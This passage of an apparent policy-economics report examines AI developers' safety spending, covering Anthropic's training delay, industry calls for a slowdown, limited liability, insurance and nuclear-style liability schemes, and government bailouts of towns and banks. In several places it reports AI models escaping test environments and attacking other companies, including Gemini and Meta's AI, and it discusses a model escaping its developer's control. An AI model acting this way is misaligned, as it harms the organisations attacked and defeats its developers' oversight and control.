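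The October and November announcements may describe overlapping delays, so adding them together could count the same weeks twice. Reports also differ on what Anthropic postponed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models but continued to release models, including updates to its best ones. Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training.

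Such a delay can cost far more than moving staff. At TechRadar's average, 100 employees cost Anthropic about $129m a year. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, or $1.3bn a week. If the next model added 10 percent to that revenue, each week of delay would postpone about $129m in sales, as much as those 100 employees cost in a year, and six weeks would postpone about $775m. The 10 percent is invented, and Anthropic might recover some of the time in later stages of training, but a count of safety staff could still leave out most of what a developer gives up.

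Other facts suggest that the delay was less expensive than it looks. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customers wanted more computing power than the company had. If Anthropic can use chips not busy with pre-training to serve some of these customers, the income would offset part of the cost. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to improve security, because a thief who copied the weights could misuse the model or sell it to a competitor.

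Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent around the announcement, according to the Financial Times as cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. However, the prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and other news may have moved the price. The shares had also been volatile since they began trading on 19 November. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

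The timing fits Anthropic's February policy, which allowed for a pause when the company had a significant lead. After the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, thezvi judged that Anthropic again clearly had the best model available. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company a few months ahead can give up six weeks and stay ahead, much as the leader in Armstrong's model can take precautions up to the size of its lead. But the ranking is one commentator's judgment, and Anthropic could have had the same lead without using it for safety.

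### Calls for a joint slowdown

Many employees of the leading AI developers asked for a slowdown that would include their competitors. In July more than a thousand of them, including senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that they warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which did not require either company to spend anything.

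Amodei made a similar case in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to admit evaluators. According to Ghaffary, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace development safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred that developers rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

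On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it has no legal force and, as Gan notes, does not limit speed.

Amodei called for binding law in his November essay. Mathur reports that his proposal would require developers to assess risks before they train or internally use a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training as well as commercial release. It also includes limits on AI systems that improve themselves and measures to control the pace of development. Anthropic adopted a small limit of its own and will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News. Amodei rejected a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian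 states might then build powerful AI first.

Developers in a race would probably ask for binding limits on everyone, while a developer that spends little on safety only because it expects a rescue probably would not. The letter and the essays therefore support the competitive explanation more than the rescue explanation, but only weakly. Developers can ask for limits without acting on them, and a law with expensive testing requirements could also protect large developers from smaller ones. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states also gives American developers a reason to keep moving even if they all agree with each other.

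### Competition and other causes of the changes

A developer that blames its rivals may be telling the truth or looking for an acceptable excuse. A company that wants to save money on testing sounds more responsible if it says that a unilateral pause would help careless competitors. Conversely, a developer whose model is late for technical reasons can describe the delay as a precaution. Because developers could give these explanations whether or not they were true, the explanations are weak evidence unless other evidence supports them.

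Other evidence supports some of the changes. Several people told the Financial Times about the shorter tests at OpenAI, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy explicitly made a pause depend on its lead over competitors. These cases show that developers considered their rivals when making decisions about safety, but not how much more they would have spent without competition, which is needed to estimate its effect.

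Experts believe the effect is large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over several rounds, seeing each other's reasons between rounds. If organisations continued their existing practices, the specialists expected competition between developers or states to be as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities, rating each 3.49 out of 5. They gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses. With practical countermeasures, they put that chance at 10 percent or less, but five other risks stayed above 10 percent.

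In another survey Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, which Trout takes as a sign that the neglect mainly concerns catastrophic risks. Such surveys record informed opinion, but the specialists had the same press reports and company statements as everyone else, so their agreement is not independent evidence of what happened inside the companies. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, which has an interest in showing that the market leaves safety underfunded.

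The 2026 increases came while competition was intense. Anthropic had just had a difficult quarter, and OpenAI gave up releasing a new model that it could have sold. Competition did not prevent either company from accepting a large delay, but it may have shortened the delays. We cannot tell from the record how long a developer without rivals would have waited.

Developers learned from the incidents that their models could break out of test environments more easily than expected. The same incidents also damaged the companies' reputations, exposed them to possible claims from the organisations their models had attacked, and drew the attention of governments. In the illustrative model, underestimating the danger lowered spending as much as rivalry did. Spending can therefore rise after an accident solely because developers understand the danger better, even if competition and expected rescue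 have not changed.

Amodei said that no incident or credible safety concern had prompted the six-week delay, and that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. That may be true of this particular decision, but the higher standard followed four months of Anthropic reviewing its own failures and watching OpenAI deal with worse ones, so the delay seems related to those failures.

No leading developer is an obvious comparison group. KTVU's list includes an attack by Meta's AI on another company, disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini. A developer without an incident of its own could still learn from the others and would face the same public anger, which Anthropic expected to affect the whole industry. Comparing companies with and without incidents would therefore underestimate the incidents' effect.

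Google's case could help separate the effect of knowing about an attack from the effect of reputational damage on safety spending. Gemini broke into the three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. If Google knew of the attacks and increased its safety spending before that date, the increase cannot have been a response to bad publicity about them. An increase that began only after 18 September would suggest more strongly that reputation or legal exposure was the cause. Distinguishing between these explanations would require monthly figures for Google's safety spending.

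Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like those in its September post. Safety's 6 percent share of computing power for July could then become a baseline, since the week it covers came before the company disclosed its own incidents and announced its staff moves. A higher share in later months would show that safety had gained computing power relative to other research. But the share would also rise if Anthropic postponed the pre-training of a large model, because total use would fall while safety research used as many chips as before.

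## Limited liability, insurance and public insurance schemes

An AI developer can spend too little on safety even if it has no rivals and expects no state rescue, because its owners cannot lose more than their stake in the company. If a developer with $100bn in assets causes $500bn of damage, the victims bear most of the loss. Insurance can make the developer pay for more of that risk in advance, but only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is.

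### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed potential injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. They are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay in full what a court ordered them to pay. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Such a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

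x + q(x)·min(H, A)

Here q(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm and A is the firm's assets. If H is larger than A, the firm ignores the excess. A developer with $100bn in assets would therefore take the same precautions against a $500bn disaster as against a $5,000bn one.

Suppose, in the illustrative model from the first section, that a disaster would do $1,000bn of harm and the developer is strictly liable for all of it. The efficient level of safety spending is then $7.8bn, but a developer with $200bn in assets spends $4.6bn, one with $60bn spends $2.2bn, and one with $20bn spends nothing.

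A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires, can work better. If the court required $7.8bn of safety spending, any developer with assets of more than about $370bn would comply, because complying would cost it less than spending too little and risking those assets. But the court would have to know how much care was enough, which is hard to judge for a new technology.

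Limited assets can also make precautions cheaper for a firm's owners. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims, so the precautions cost the owners nothing. Trout explains that this matters little for rare disasters, because nearly always no disaster occurs and the owners bear the cost themselves.

Firms close to bankruptcy have little left to lose, and they seem to take less care. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US firms that went bankrupt and held permits limiting what they could release into public waterways. The rate at which they exceeded those limits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed.

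A shortage of cash could produce the same pattern. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had fewer spills when their cash flow was high that year or had been high earlier. Future cash flow had no such relationship, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher cash flow and the fewer spills. Spills also rose after events that reduced firms' resources. These studies show that poorer firms pollute more, but they don't clearly separate firms that cannot afford precautions from those that have too little reason to take them.

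Creditors can supply part of the missing incentive. A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil made it harder for firms to escape some environmental liabilities through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) found in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* that bond prices fell and loans became more expensive after the ruling. The ruling gave lenders to firms near bankruptcy a financial reason to press for lower emissions. A similar rule for AI could give banks that finance data centres a reason to ask about safety.

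### Future profits and the fear of closure

In Shavell's basic model, a firm can lose only what it owns today. But when a firm closes or passes to its creditors, its owners also lose its future profits. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added this loss in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), which Trout describes. In their model, a firm can fail because an accident leaves it with claims it cannot pay, or because it earns too little.

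If accidents are the main threat to a firm's survival, owners take more care to protect future profits, sometimes more than is efficient. If poor earnings are the main threat, each dollar spent on care brings the firm closer to failure, so owners take less care than is efficient, and less than limited assets alone would lead them to take.

In the illustrative model, a developer with $200bn in assets and another $100bn in future profits has $300bn to lose in a disaster, so it spends $5.4bn on safety, compared with $4.6bn without the future profits. If each additional $1bn of safety spending also raises its chance of commercial failure by one percentage point, the expected loss of future profits adds $1bn to the cost of that spending. c then doubles to 2, and the developer spends only $4.0bn. The same future profits can therefore raise or lower safety spending, depending on whether disaster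 or commercial failure is the greater threat to the developer.

Nancy Rose's 1990 study in the *Journal of Political Economy* covered 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher accident rates, particularly among smaller carriers. This fits Evans and Gilpatric's prediction, but less profitable airlines may also have had less money for maintenance. Crashes kill an airline's own customers, which gives airlines a commercial reason for care that is weaker when the victims are strangers.

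Evans and Gilpatric's model fits AI start-ups less well than established firms. They assume that a firm's profits cluster around one likely value, but acknowledge that a firm launching a major new product may either succeed greatly or fail. In that case, having more assets can lead it to take less care. They also assume that care never increases sales, but safety work that makes an AI model more reliable can do so.

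### Whether AI developers could pay $20bn

Trout asked in 2025 whether the leading developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20bn. He chose the figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not because it is the likely cost of an AI disaster. The table gives the approximate financial figures he used and his conclusions.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Market value | Able to pay $20bn? |
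|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Hundreds of billions each | Trillions each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | $3.7bn in 2024 | $300bn | Only if investors provided more money |
| Anthropic | $2bn | $60bn | Probably not, unless investors provided more money |
| xAI | $0.1bn | $80bn | More likely than the other start-ups, with Elon Musk's backing |
| Mistral | $0.03bn | $6bn | Probably not |

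The large technology companies each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. The start-ups' main assets were software, reputation and staff, which creditors could not easily sell. Staff could also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised money from investors to pay damages, but the disaster that caused the damages could have frightened investors away.

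Both companies have since grown enormously. Anthropic now has quarterly revenue of $16.8bn and is worth around $1.3 trillion. In Trout's analysis, a $20bn liability was a third of the company's value, but it would now be about 1.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue rose to $13bn in 2025, and investors valued it at $852bn in March 2026, according to Reuters. Both companies could probably now survive a $20bn judgment, at least while investors remain confident.

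*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives the cost of Hurricane Katrina as $125bn and that of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States as $16 trillion. Anthropic's entire market value would cover 8 percent of the pandemic's cost, and its shares would lose much of their value if it caused a disaster on that scale. Growth has therefore made the leading start-ups more responsive to the risk of accidents costing tens of billions of dollars, but has had much less effect on their response to the largest risks.

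Even a rich company can limit how much it could lose by placing a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. Trout's test also assumes that a court would hold the developer liable. Victims who could not prove that a particular model had caused their losses would recover nothing, however rich the developer was.

### How insurance changes care

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy insurance against claims it could never pay, but governments can require it to do so. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to increase the insured party's level of care when insurers can observe it and reduce it when they cannot.

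For example, suppose a developer with $50bn in assets could cause $60bn of harm. Without insurance, it would spend $1.8bn on safety in the illustrative model. The government then requires insurance for the first $20bn of losses. If the insurer sees every precaution and lowers the premium accordingly, the developer takes the full $60bn into account and spends $2.2bn, the efficient amount. If the insurer charges the same whatever the developer does, the developer considers only the $40bn it would still have to pay and spends $1.4bn.

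The alternative to insurance is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This gives them more to lose, but Shavell warns that it can keep firms with little money out of worthwhile activities. Evans and Gilpatric prefer it to insurance for firms in financial distress. Trout objects that if the law closes any firm whose assets fall below a limit, raising the limit puts more firms at risk of closure.

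Insurers have several ways to encourage care besides the premium. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists audits, safety standards as a condition of cover, and refusal to pay when a customer has been reckless. Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires but now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. Insurers could similarly pay experts to attack an AI model before insuring it. Where insurers cannot judge a developer's precautions, they can still charge more for larger operations, which discourages excessive activity but does not reward careful work.

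Sometimes an insurer saves more by hiring lawyers than by preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's risk, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout therefore recommends disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes.

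### Why insurers exclude AI risks

More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions. AIG, for instance, obtained permission but said it had no current plan to apply one.

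Insurers normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, so that premiums from all customers cover the losses of the few who have accidents in any one year. A fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of companies at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments. Insurers also cannot easily see how their customers use AI, and the cost of past failures varies too much to give a reliable average. CSIS cites one failure that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and another that led Anthropic to agree to a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

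Developers can buy little insurance cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300m of insurance for new AI risks while facing claims for billions. Anthropic agreed to pay a legal settlement from its own funds. Both companies have considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Because a captive relies on the parent's own reserves, no independent insurer questions the parent's precautions unless the captive buys further cover from one.

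Insurers' withdrawal has mixed effects on developers' care. A developer without insurance has more of its own money at risk, which encourages caution about losses up to the value of its assets. But it also loses the scrutiny of an insurer with a financial reason to find faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover worth billions could be available by 2030 if insurers shared incident data and developed common standards. It predicts that the largest disasters will require other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers or government support.

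### The American nuclear scheme

Congress faced a similar problem when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their total liability. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. Under the federal rules in force since January 2024, compensation comes in layers.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
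|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500m |
| Next | The owners of all reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158m per reactor, or $15bn from about 95 reactors |
| Anything above this | Nobody is obliged to pay; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay for the second layer only after an accident exhausts the first. Each then owes its share of the excess, in instalments of at most about $25m a year per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can cover legal costs and further claims, bringing the total to about $16bn.

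The second layer gives an individual operator little reason to be careful, because the operator would pay the same $158m per reactor whether its own reactor or someone else's caused the accident. Inspections by regulators and insurers, and the risk of losing its own reactor, give it stronger reasons.

Shared insurance gives each nuclear plant owner an interest in how the others behave. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Utilities cooperated partly because of the shared insurance, but also because they feared public anger and stricter regulation.

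In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. Trout writes that the insurers' estimate was about the right size. This suggests that insurers can price a new danger with little data when they know they will have to pay for the losses.

Trout's 2024 proposal for AI copies much of this scheme. Developers of the most advanced models would carry strict and exclusive liability for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. Exclusive liability means victims could claim only from the developer, not from the businesses that used its model. He argues that a limit does no harm if it is well above what developers could pay, and doubts that a limit far above $200bn would make them more careful. But developers have since become much richer.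 A limit of $200bn could now protect Alphabet or Anthropic from claims they might be able to pay, giving them less reason to be careful.

The comparison with nuclear power has other limits. CSIS points out that the American scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. AI models run inside thousands of businesses, and one faulty model can cause losses in all of them.

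### Public premiums and shared liability

Governments could insure against disasters that private insurers will not cover. They could charge developers for this insurance, whereas developers pay nothing for support they merely expect. Early nuclear operators paid the government for such cover, but the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

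In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its effective computing power and the estimated risk of various disasters. In principle, a fee equal to the expected harm that the developer could not pay for would solve the judgment-proof problem. In the illustrative model, a developer with $200bn in assets would then raise its safety spending from $4.6bn to $7.8bn.

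The risk is hard to estimate because developers know the most about their models but want a low fee. Trout proposes surveying independent experts as well as developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Respondents earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most of the others to answer honestly earn the most by answering honestly themselves. A developer still has a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore its answer when setting that developer's fee.

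Part of the money would go to safety research that benefits all developers. The government would add more to projects with many contributors, using a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is calculated by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1m, the project would receive $16m, of which the government would pay $12m. If one developer gave the full $4m, the government would add nothing. This favours research that several developers find useful, but it also gives developers a reason to disguise one contribution as several.

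Charging by computing power could have the same weakness as the nuclear fees. A developer would pay more for training a larger model, but better safeguards would lower its fee only if the experts knew about them and the fee reflected their judgment. Trout acknowledges that both the survey and the funding method need more testing.

Friedman instead proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the plan on American guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

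If a developer with $200bn causes $1,000bn of damage and five rivals share the remaining $800bn equally, each rival owes $160bn. Each therefore has a strong reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them. But the developer at fault still loses only its $200bn. Its own reason for care does not change, apart from a smaller share of any bill for a rival's disaster, so the plan depends on whether its rivals can influence it. They would need access to its safety tests, and Friedman suggests exempting agreements on such access from competition law.

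Friedman would normally make a developer use up its own money before its rivals paid anything, so that it could not pass on a loss it could bear. He would allow exceptions for a company whose failure could set back safety research or leave its technology to a less careful owner. These exceptions would weaken the incentive to be careful, especially for a large developer confident of qualifying. The plan could also fail when victims needed it most, because a serious AI disaster might destroy much of the rivals' value too. What each developer owes depends more on its size than on its care, so a small, reckless developer could owe less than a large, careful one.

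### Laws that limit or extend liability

The United States has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act for AI. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. For now, ordinary liability law applies, and a victim often has to prove that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that, as Trout describes it, would have more clearly made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. A law the state passed in 2025 instead requires large developers to report their safeguards, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also concentrates on safety plans and incident reports. These laws do not settle who pays after a disaster, but the records they require could help victims prove negligence.

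Two federal bills introduced in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. This would reduce what developers could lose, mainly for everyday errors. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court, which would increase developers' potential losses up to the amount they could pay.

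From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software, including AI, and victims of defective products do not have to prove negligence. The rules apply to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so they probably would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

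Developers also limit their liability by contract. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, except for some copyright claims. A customer that paid $1m in that period could lose $50m through a faulty model and recover at most $1m. People who haven't signed such a contract can still sue for their full losses, but the limit weakens the pressure customers would otherwise put on developers.

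### Losses that nobody can compensate

Neither liability nor insurance can compensate for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid. For this risk, Trout's proposed fee would in effect be a tax on dangerous development. It could still discourage such development and pay for research.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested increasing the damages for smaller accidents that could have become far worse. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $10m of damage, a court could order the developer to pay much more because a similar escape might have been catastrophic. The developer would then have a reason to prevent such escapes while it could still be punished for them. Trout doubts that courts could reliably estimate the link between small and large disasters, and expects some developers to spend money on lawyers instead of safety. The method also fails if the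 first serious accident kills everyone, because there would have been no smaller accident to punish.

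## How expected rescue changed the behaviour of local governments and banks

Unlike insurance, a state rescue usually costs a firm nothing in advance, and the firm may expect one even if the government has promised not to rescue it. Most of the evidence on how such expectations change behaviour comes from local governments and banks, which states have rescued many times.

### Why governments rescue after promising not to

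In a 1986 article, Kornai, who coined the term "soft budget constraint", listed the ways a state can keep a loss-making firm in business: subsidies, lower taxes, loans on easy terms and official prices that cover the firm's costs. A state can therefore rescue an organisation without announcing a bailout. Managers who could count on this help put more effort into bargaining with officials and less into cutting costs.

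Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland extended the idea in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003) to any organisation with a supporter that may cover its deficits. The supporter can be a government or a bank that keeps lending to a failing customer. The damage comes from the expectation of further rescues, because a rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have made anyone careless beforehand.

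Mathias Dewatripont and Maskin showed in 1995 that a supporter may pay again even if it cares only about money. Suppose a bank lends $100m to a project that turns out to need another $100m and will then repay only $130m in total. The bank would have refused at the start if it had known the full cost. But once the first $100m is spent, lending another $100m would bring in $130m, so the bank lends again. A borrower who foresees this has less reason to avoid bad projects.

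A town and a central government can end up in the same position. In an invented example, a town borrows $100m that it cannot repay and spends it on projects worth $70m to its residents. If the central government then refuses to pay the debt, the town has to close services and raise taxes, which costs its residents $120m. The rest of the country loses $150m, because lenders write off their loans and people from nearby towns lose a hospital they used.

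| What happens | Town's residents | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| The town balances its budget | $0 | $0 |
| The town borrows and the government pays | +$70m | −$100m |
| The town borrows and the government refuses | −$50m | −$150m |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. Once the town is in crisis, paying costs the rest of the country $50m less than refusing, so a government that acts for the rest of the country pays. The town foresees this and borrows, although the country as a whole loses $30m. If the town expected a refusal, it would balance its budget and the government would never have to refuse.

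A promise to refuse a rescue does not change any of these numbers. The government makes the promise before the town borrows, but keeping it afterwards would still cost $50m. Borrowing is worth the risk if the town thinks the chance of rescue is above 42 percent.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is an example of how local governments can come to expect rescue. According to *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft-Budget Constraints in Newfoundland*, the province has repeatedly helped its towns when commodity prices fell, most recently in 2015 and 2016. It took over entire municipal debts and gave towns longer to repay. The province must also approve towns' long-term borrowing and often guarantees it, so it can hardly deny some responsibility for the debts.

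### What could make a refusal credible

A government can make it cheaper to refuse a rescue by preparing for failure. If a bankruptcy procedure kept the hospital open and reduced the damage to the rest of the country from $150m to $90m, refusing would cost less than paying $100m, and the town would have no reason to expect help. The government would not need to promise to refuse, because refusing would be its cheapest option in a crisis.

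A government may also refuse a rescue to protect its reputation. In the example, refusing costs an additional $50m now, which is worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of preventing another $100m rescue. But the savings come later, perhaps under a different government, while the hospital's closure is in the news immediately. A government that expects many similar cases has more to gain from refusing than one that expects a single case.

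A law against bailouts helps only if breaking or repealing it would harm the government more than a bailout would benefit it. Refusing a bailout is even harder when central grants fund most of a town's services, because voters may then blame the central government if those services close.

Governments can also attach unpleasant terms to a rescue. Kaiser (2008), in *Restricted Bailouts and the Commitment Problem in Federations*, points out that standard models treat a bailout as a simple transfer of money, whereas in practice it often comes with obligations such as savings targets. In the example, terms that cost residents more than $70m would make borrowing a bad deal even if rescue were certain. However, the government has to enforce these terms after the crisis, and it may be tempted to relax them if they cause enough hardship.

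Guo (2025), in *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints*, looks for a condition under which a higher government does best never to rescue anyone. For every town, the first dollar of rescue must cost the government at least

(γ·ω/λ)·h

where γ is what a dollar of ordinary grants costs the government, and ω and λ measure how much the town values a dollar of rescue and a dollar of grants. The term h is the density of towns at that town's level of need, divided by the share of towns that need even more. The condition implies that a government can refuse more easily when rescues are expensive and ordinary grants are cheap.

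However, the condition cannot hold in Guo's model. The model caps need, and h grows without bound as need approaches the cap, because hardly any towns need more. If towns are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the scale of need, h is 2 at the midpoint, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. No matter how costly the first dollar of rescue is, the formula gives a higher value for the neediest towns, so the model always allows some rescue. This result is purely theoretical, but it fits the common experience that governments find it hardest to refuse the most desperate cases.

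### Size, spillovers and the tax bill

Governments rescue a town mainly because its collapse would hurt people elsewhere. *Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin, 1997) formally models this motive. In the model, a town provides a service, such as vaccination, that also protects people in other towns. The central government offers to pay part of the cost, and the town decides how much to contribute. If the town contributes too little, the central government can take over and pay for the service itself, acting only in the interest of people outside the town.

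Outsiders benefit most from the first units of the service. They gain a great deal when a town vaccinates its children but almost nothing when it pays for cosmetic surgery, so a rescue provides only a basic service. In the simpler version of the model, if the town contributes a little more, the government reduces its help so that the service stays the same. A town that wants a rescue may then contribute nothing, since a small contribution would cost its residents money without improving the service.

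Wildasin calculated how large a local government must be to get a rescue and how large it must be to want one. The table gives these sizes as shares of the national population. The ranges in the last column depend on how much residents value the service for themselves.

| Benefit to outsiders | Smallest that would receive a rescue | Smallest that would want one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 34% | None, even at 50% |
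| Medium | 21% | From 34% to more than 50% |
| High | 7% | From 16% to 20% |

Larger places get help because their failure removes more of the benefit that others enjoy. Many places that could get a rescue avoid it because they would lose control of the service and receive less of it than they want. Higher governments intervened when New York ran into financial trouble in the 1970s, and later when Philadelphia and Washington did. Such interventions often give a special board power to cut spending or dismiss staff.

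Under the model, a government can also rescue a large city and still credibly refuse a small town, because the small town's failure would do too little harm to others. Merging small towns into a large one could therefore create a new expectation of rescue. But Wildasin's figures come from one set of equations chosen for convenience, and they concern places with up to half of a country's population, which resemble provinces more than towns. His analysis also covers when places stop budgeting responsibly, but not what happens once several seek a rescue at once.

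Pennsylvania gave much the same reason when it passed a law in 1991 to deal with Philadelphia's finances. The law stated that the city's failure to provide essential services would harm people in the rest of the state as well as its own residents. It applied only to cities of the largest class, and Philadelphia was the only city in that class.

Evidence from other places does not clearly show that larger governments are more likely to be rescued. *Size and soft budget constraints* (Crivelli and Staal, 2006) states that much evidence contradicts the idea that local governments get bailouts because they are too big to fail. Small places are cheap to rescue, and a large share of the people who use a small town's hospital may live elsewhere. Many of the municipalities rescued in Newfoundland were small. The harm that a place's failure would do to outsiders probably predicts rescue better than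 population alone.

A rescued region helps pay for its own rescue through national taxes. *Bailouts in a Federation* (Goodspeed, 2002) analyses this cost in a model where a central government seeks votes by giving more money to regions that borrow. If one of ten equal regions borrows $100m and the central government covers $60m of it from national taxes, the region pays the other $40m plus a tenth of the $60m, or $46m in total. The other nine regions pay $54m. The borrowing region ignores their share, so it borrows too much.

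The incentive to overborrow can disappear if the government treats all regions alike. If it gives $60m to each of the ten regions, national taxes rise by $600m and the borrower pays $60m of that. Its debt then costs it the full $100m, as if there were no rescue. Goodspeed found that the higher taxes needed to fund grants to other regions can therefore lead to efficient borrowing even though bailouts continue. An AI developer pays only a tiny share of national taxes, so it would bear almost none of the cost of a rescue funded from general revenue. It would bear more if the rescue were funded by a levy on AI developers alone.

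### Swedish municipalities

The best measurement of these effects on local governments comes from Sweden. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) studied municipalities that could receive additional grants from the central government. It reports that the government made 1,408 of these discretionary grants between 1979 and 1992, or about 100 a year. Municipalities therefore had many chances to learn how generous the government was.

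Nobody recorded what the municipalities expected, so researchers had to infer it. High debt may have been the reason some municipalities received help, so comparing their debts with those of the others would not show the effect of expecting it. An earlier version of the analysis covered 286 municipalities and 1,697 grants from 1974 to 1992. Assuming that municipalities formed sensible expectations from what they had seen, the researchers used each municipality's past grants, and grants to other municipalities, to isolate differences in expected help that did not come from its current debt. They then measured how debt changed with those expectations.

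Pettersson-Lidbom found that a municipality increased its debt by more than 20 percent, on average, when it went from a hard to a soft budget constraint. In the earlier version of the paper, the increase was 6 to 10 percent for a municipality that was certain of a rescue, compared with one that had no chance. For a municipality with debts of 500m kronor, the earlier estimate implies additional borrowing of 30m to 50m, and the later one more than 100m. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends on the data and method.

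Past grants are also an imperfect measure of expectations. A municipality with a shrinking population may receive help repeatedly and borrow more for reasons unrelated to expected help. If the analysis did not fully account for such lasting differences between municipalities, it would overstate the effect of expecting help. Higher debt is not always careless either, because a municipality may borrow to build a school it needs. The Swedish evidence is still much stronger than a list of bailouts, because it connects expectations of help with what municipalities did before the next grant.

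### German banks before and after a guarantee

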